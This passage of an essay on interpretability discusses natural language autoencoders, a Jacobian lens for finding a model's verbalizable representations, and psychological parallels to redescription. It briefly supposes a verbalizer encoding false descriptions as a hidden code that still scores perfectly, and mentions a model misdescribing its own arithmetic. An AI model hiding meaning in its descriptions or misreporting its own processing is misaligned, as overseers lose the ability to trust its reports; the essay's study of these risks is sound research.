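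The training score doesn't solve this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the description is true. In principle, a verbalizer could write "dogs" whenever the text was a recipe, and a reconstructor could learn to turn "dogs" into the activation for recipes, so the match would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But this test would not reveal a consistent swap of topics, because paraphrasing and translation leave the topic unchanged.

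*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment close to this case. Some autoencoders started out writing implausible descriptions, and training raised their plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started with more plausible descriptions, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen at larger scale. In Anthropic's larger models, the descriptions became more informative over training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Much of their readability may therefore come from the summaries used at the start of training, and whether the descriptions are true has to be tested separately, for example with the edit from rabbit to mouse.

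### The part of a model that it can put into words

These methods impose English on a model from outside. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the representations that a model is itself ready to express. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing each token, immediately or later in the text. The estimate is an average over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects what the activation generally disposes the model to say. For an activation h in a given layer, leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all tokens are

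W_U J h,

where J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W_U converts the last layer's activations into token scores.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote neither. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with complex reasoning.

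Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, which limits what a model could report about itself. A log compiled from such reports would miss most of the processing behind the model's grammar and simple recall. The boundary of the J-space is approximate, because the basic lens has directions only for single tokens and many concepts take several words to express.

The researchers defined the J-space with a vocabulary, so we should expect it to contain words. It is more informative that the same directions matter for reasoning, because the definition doesn't guarantee that. People can also describe some of what lies outside the J-space. The paper gives the length of a line in characters as an example of low-level bookkeeping, and researchers have described that mechanism with a short formula. What an outside observer can work out is also a separate question from what a model can report.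 Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own addition wrongly, but an attribution graph revealed the steps.

### Does redescription report knowledge or create it?

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a network can have knowledge that guides its skill without being able to use that knowledge for anything else. They proposed that people go further through *representational redescription*, in which the mind, after mastering a task, recodes what it has learned in forms that other mental processes can use.

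Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. The youngest, who could already draw ordinary houses and people well, mostly changed the shape or size of a part or left a part out. Older children also moved parts around and added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. By then they could take apart and recombine their knowledge of how to draw a house.

An earlier experiment with Bärbel Inhelder shows that the new form can differ from the old. Children tried to balance blocks on a narrow bar, some with a hidden weight at one end. Four-year-olds often succeeded by feel. Six-year-olds tended to put every block at its midpoint and failed with the weighted ones, while eight-year-olds balanced both kinds. The six-year-olds' rule, "things balance in the middle", was a new theory rather than a description of what the younger children's hands had been doing.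 It was easier to state and to apply elsewhere, but at first it was less accurate.

A verbal description of a network can be new in the same way. Unlike a list of activations, the sentence "the model plans to end with 'rabbit'" can be denied, checked or combined with other sentences. It is still a report on the network if changing what it describes changes the network's behaviour as predicted.

A result from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a description of a network's activations reports a concept the network uses or adds one. The language model Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations may have held information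 that the model did not use when asked directly. But the verbalizer, the trained language model that wrote the descriptions, may have worked out the writer's age from subtler clues in the activations. To test this, researchers could find the direction that seems to carry age, remove it from Qwen3-8B's activations, and see whether the model stops adapting its replies to older and younger writers. If its replies don't change, the verbalizer has probably supplied a concept that the model was not using.
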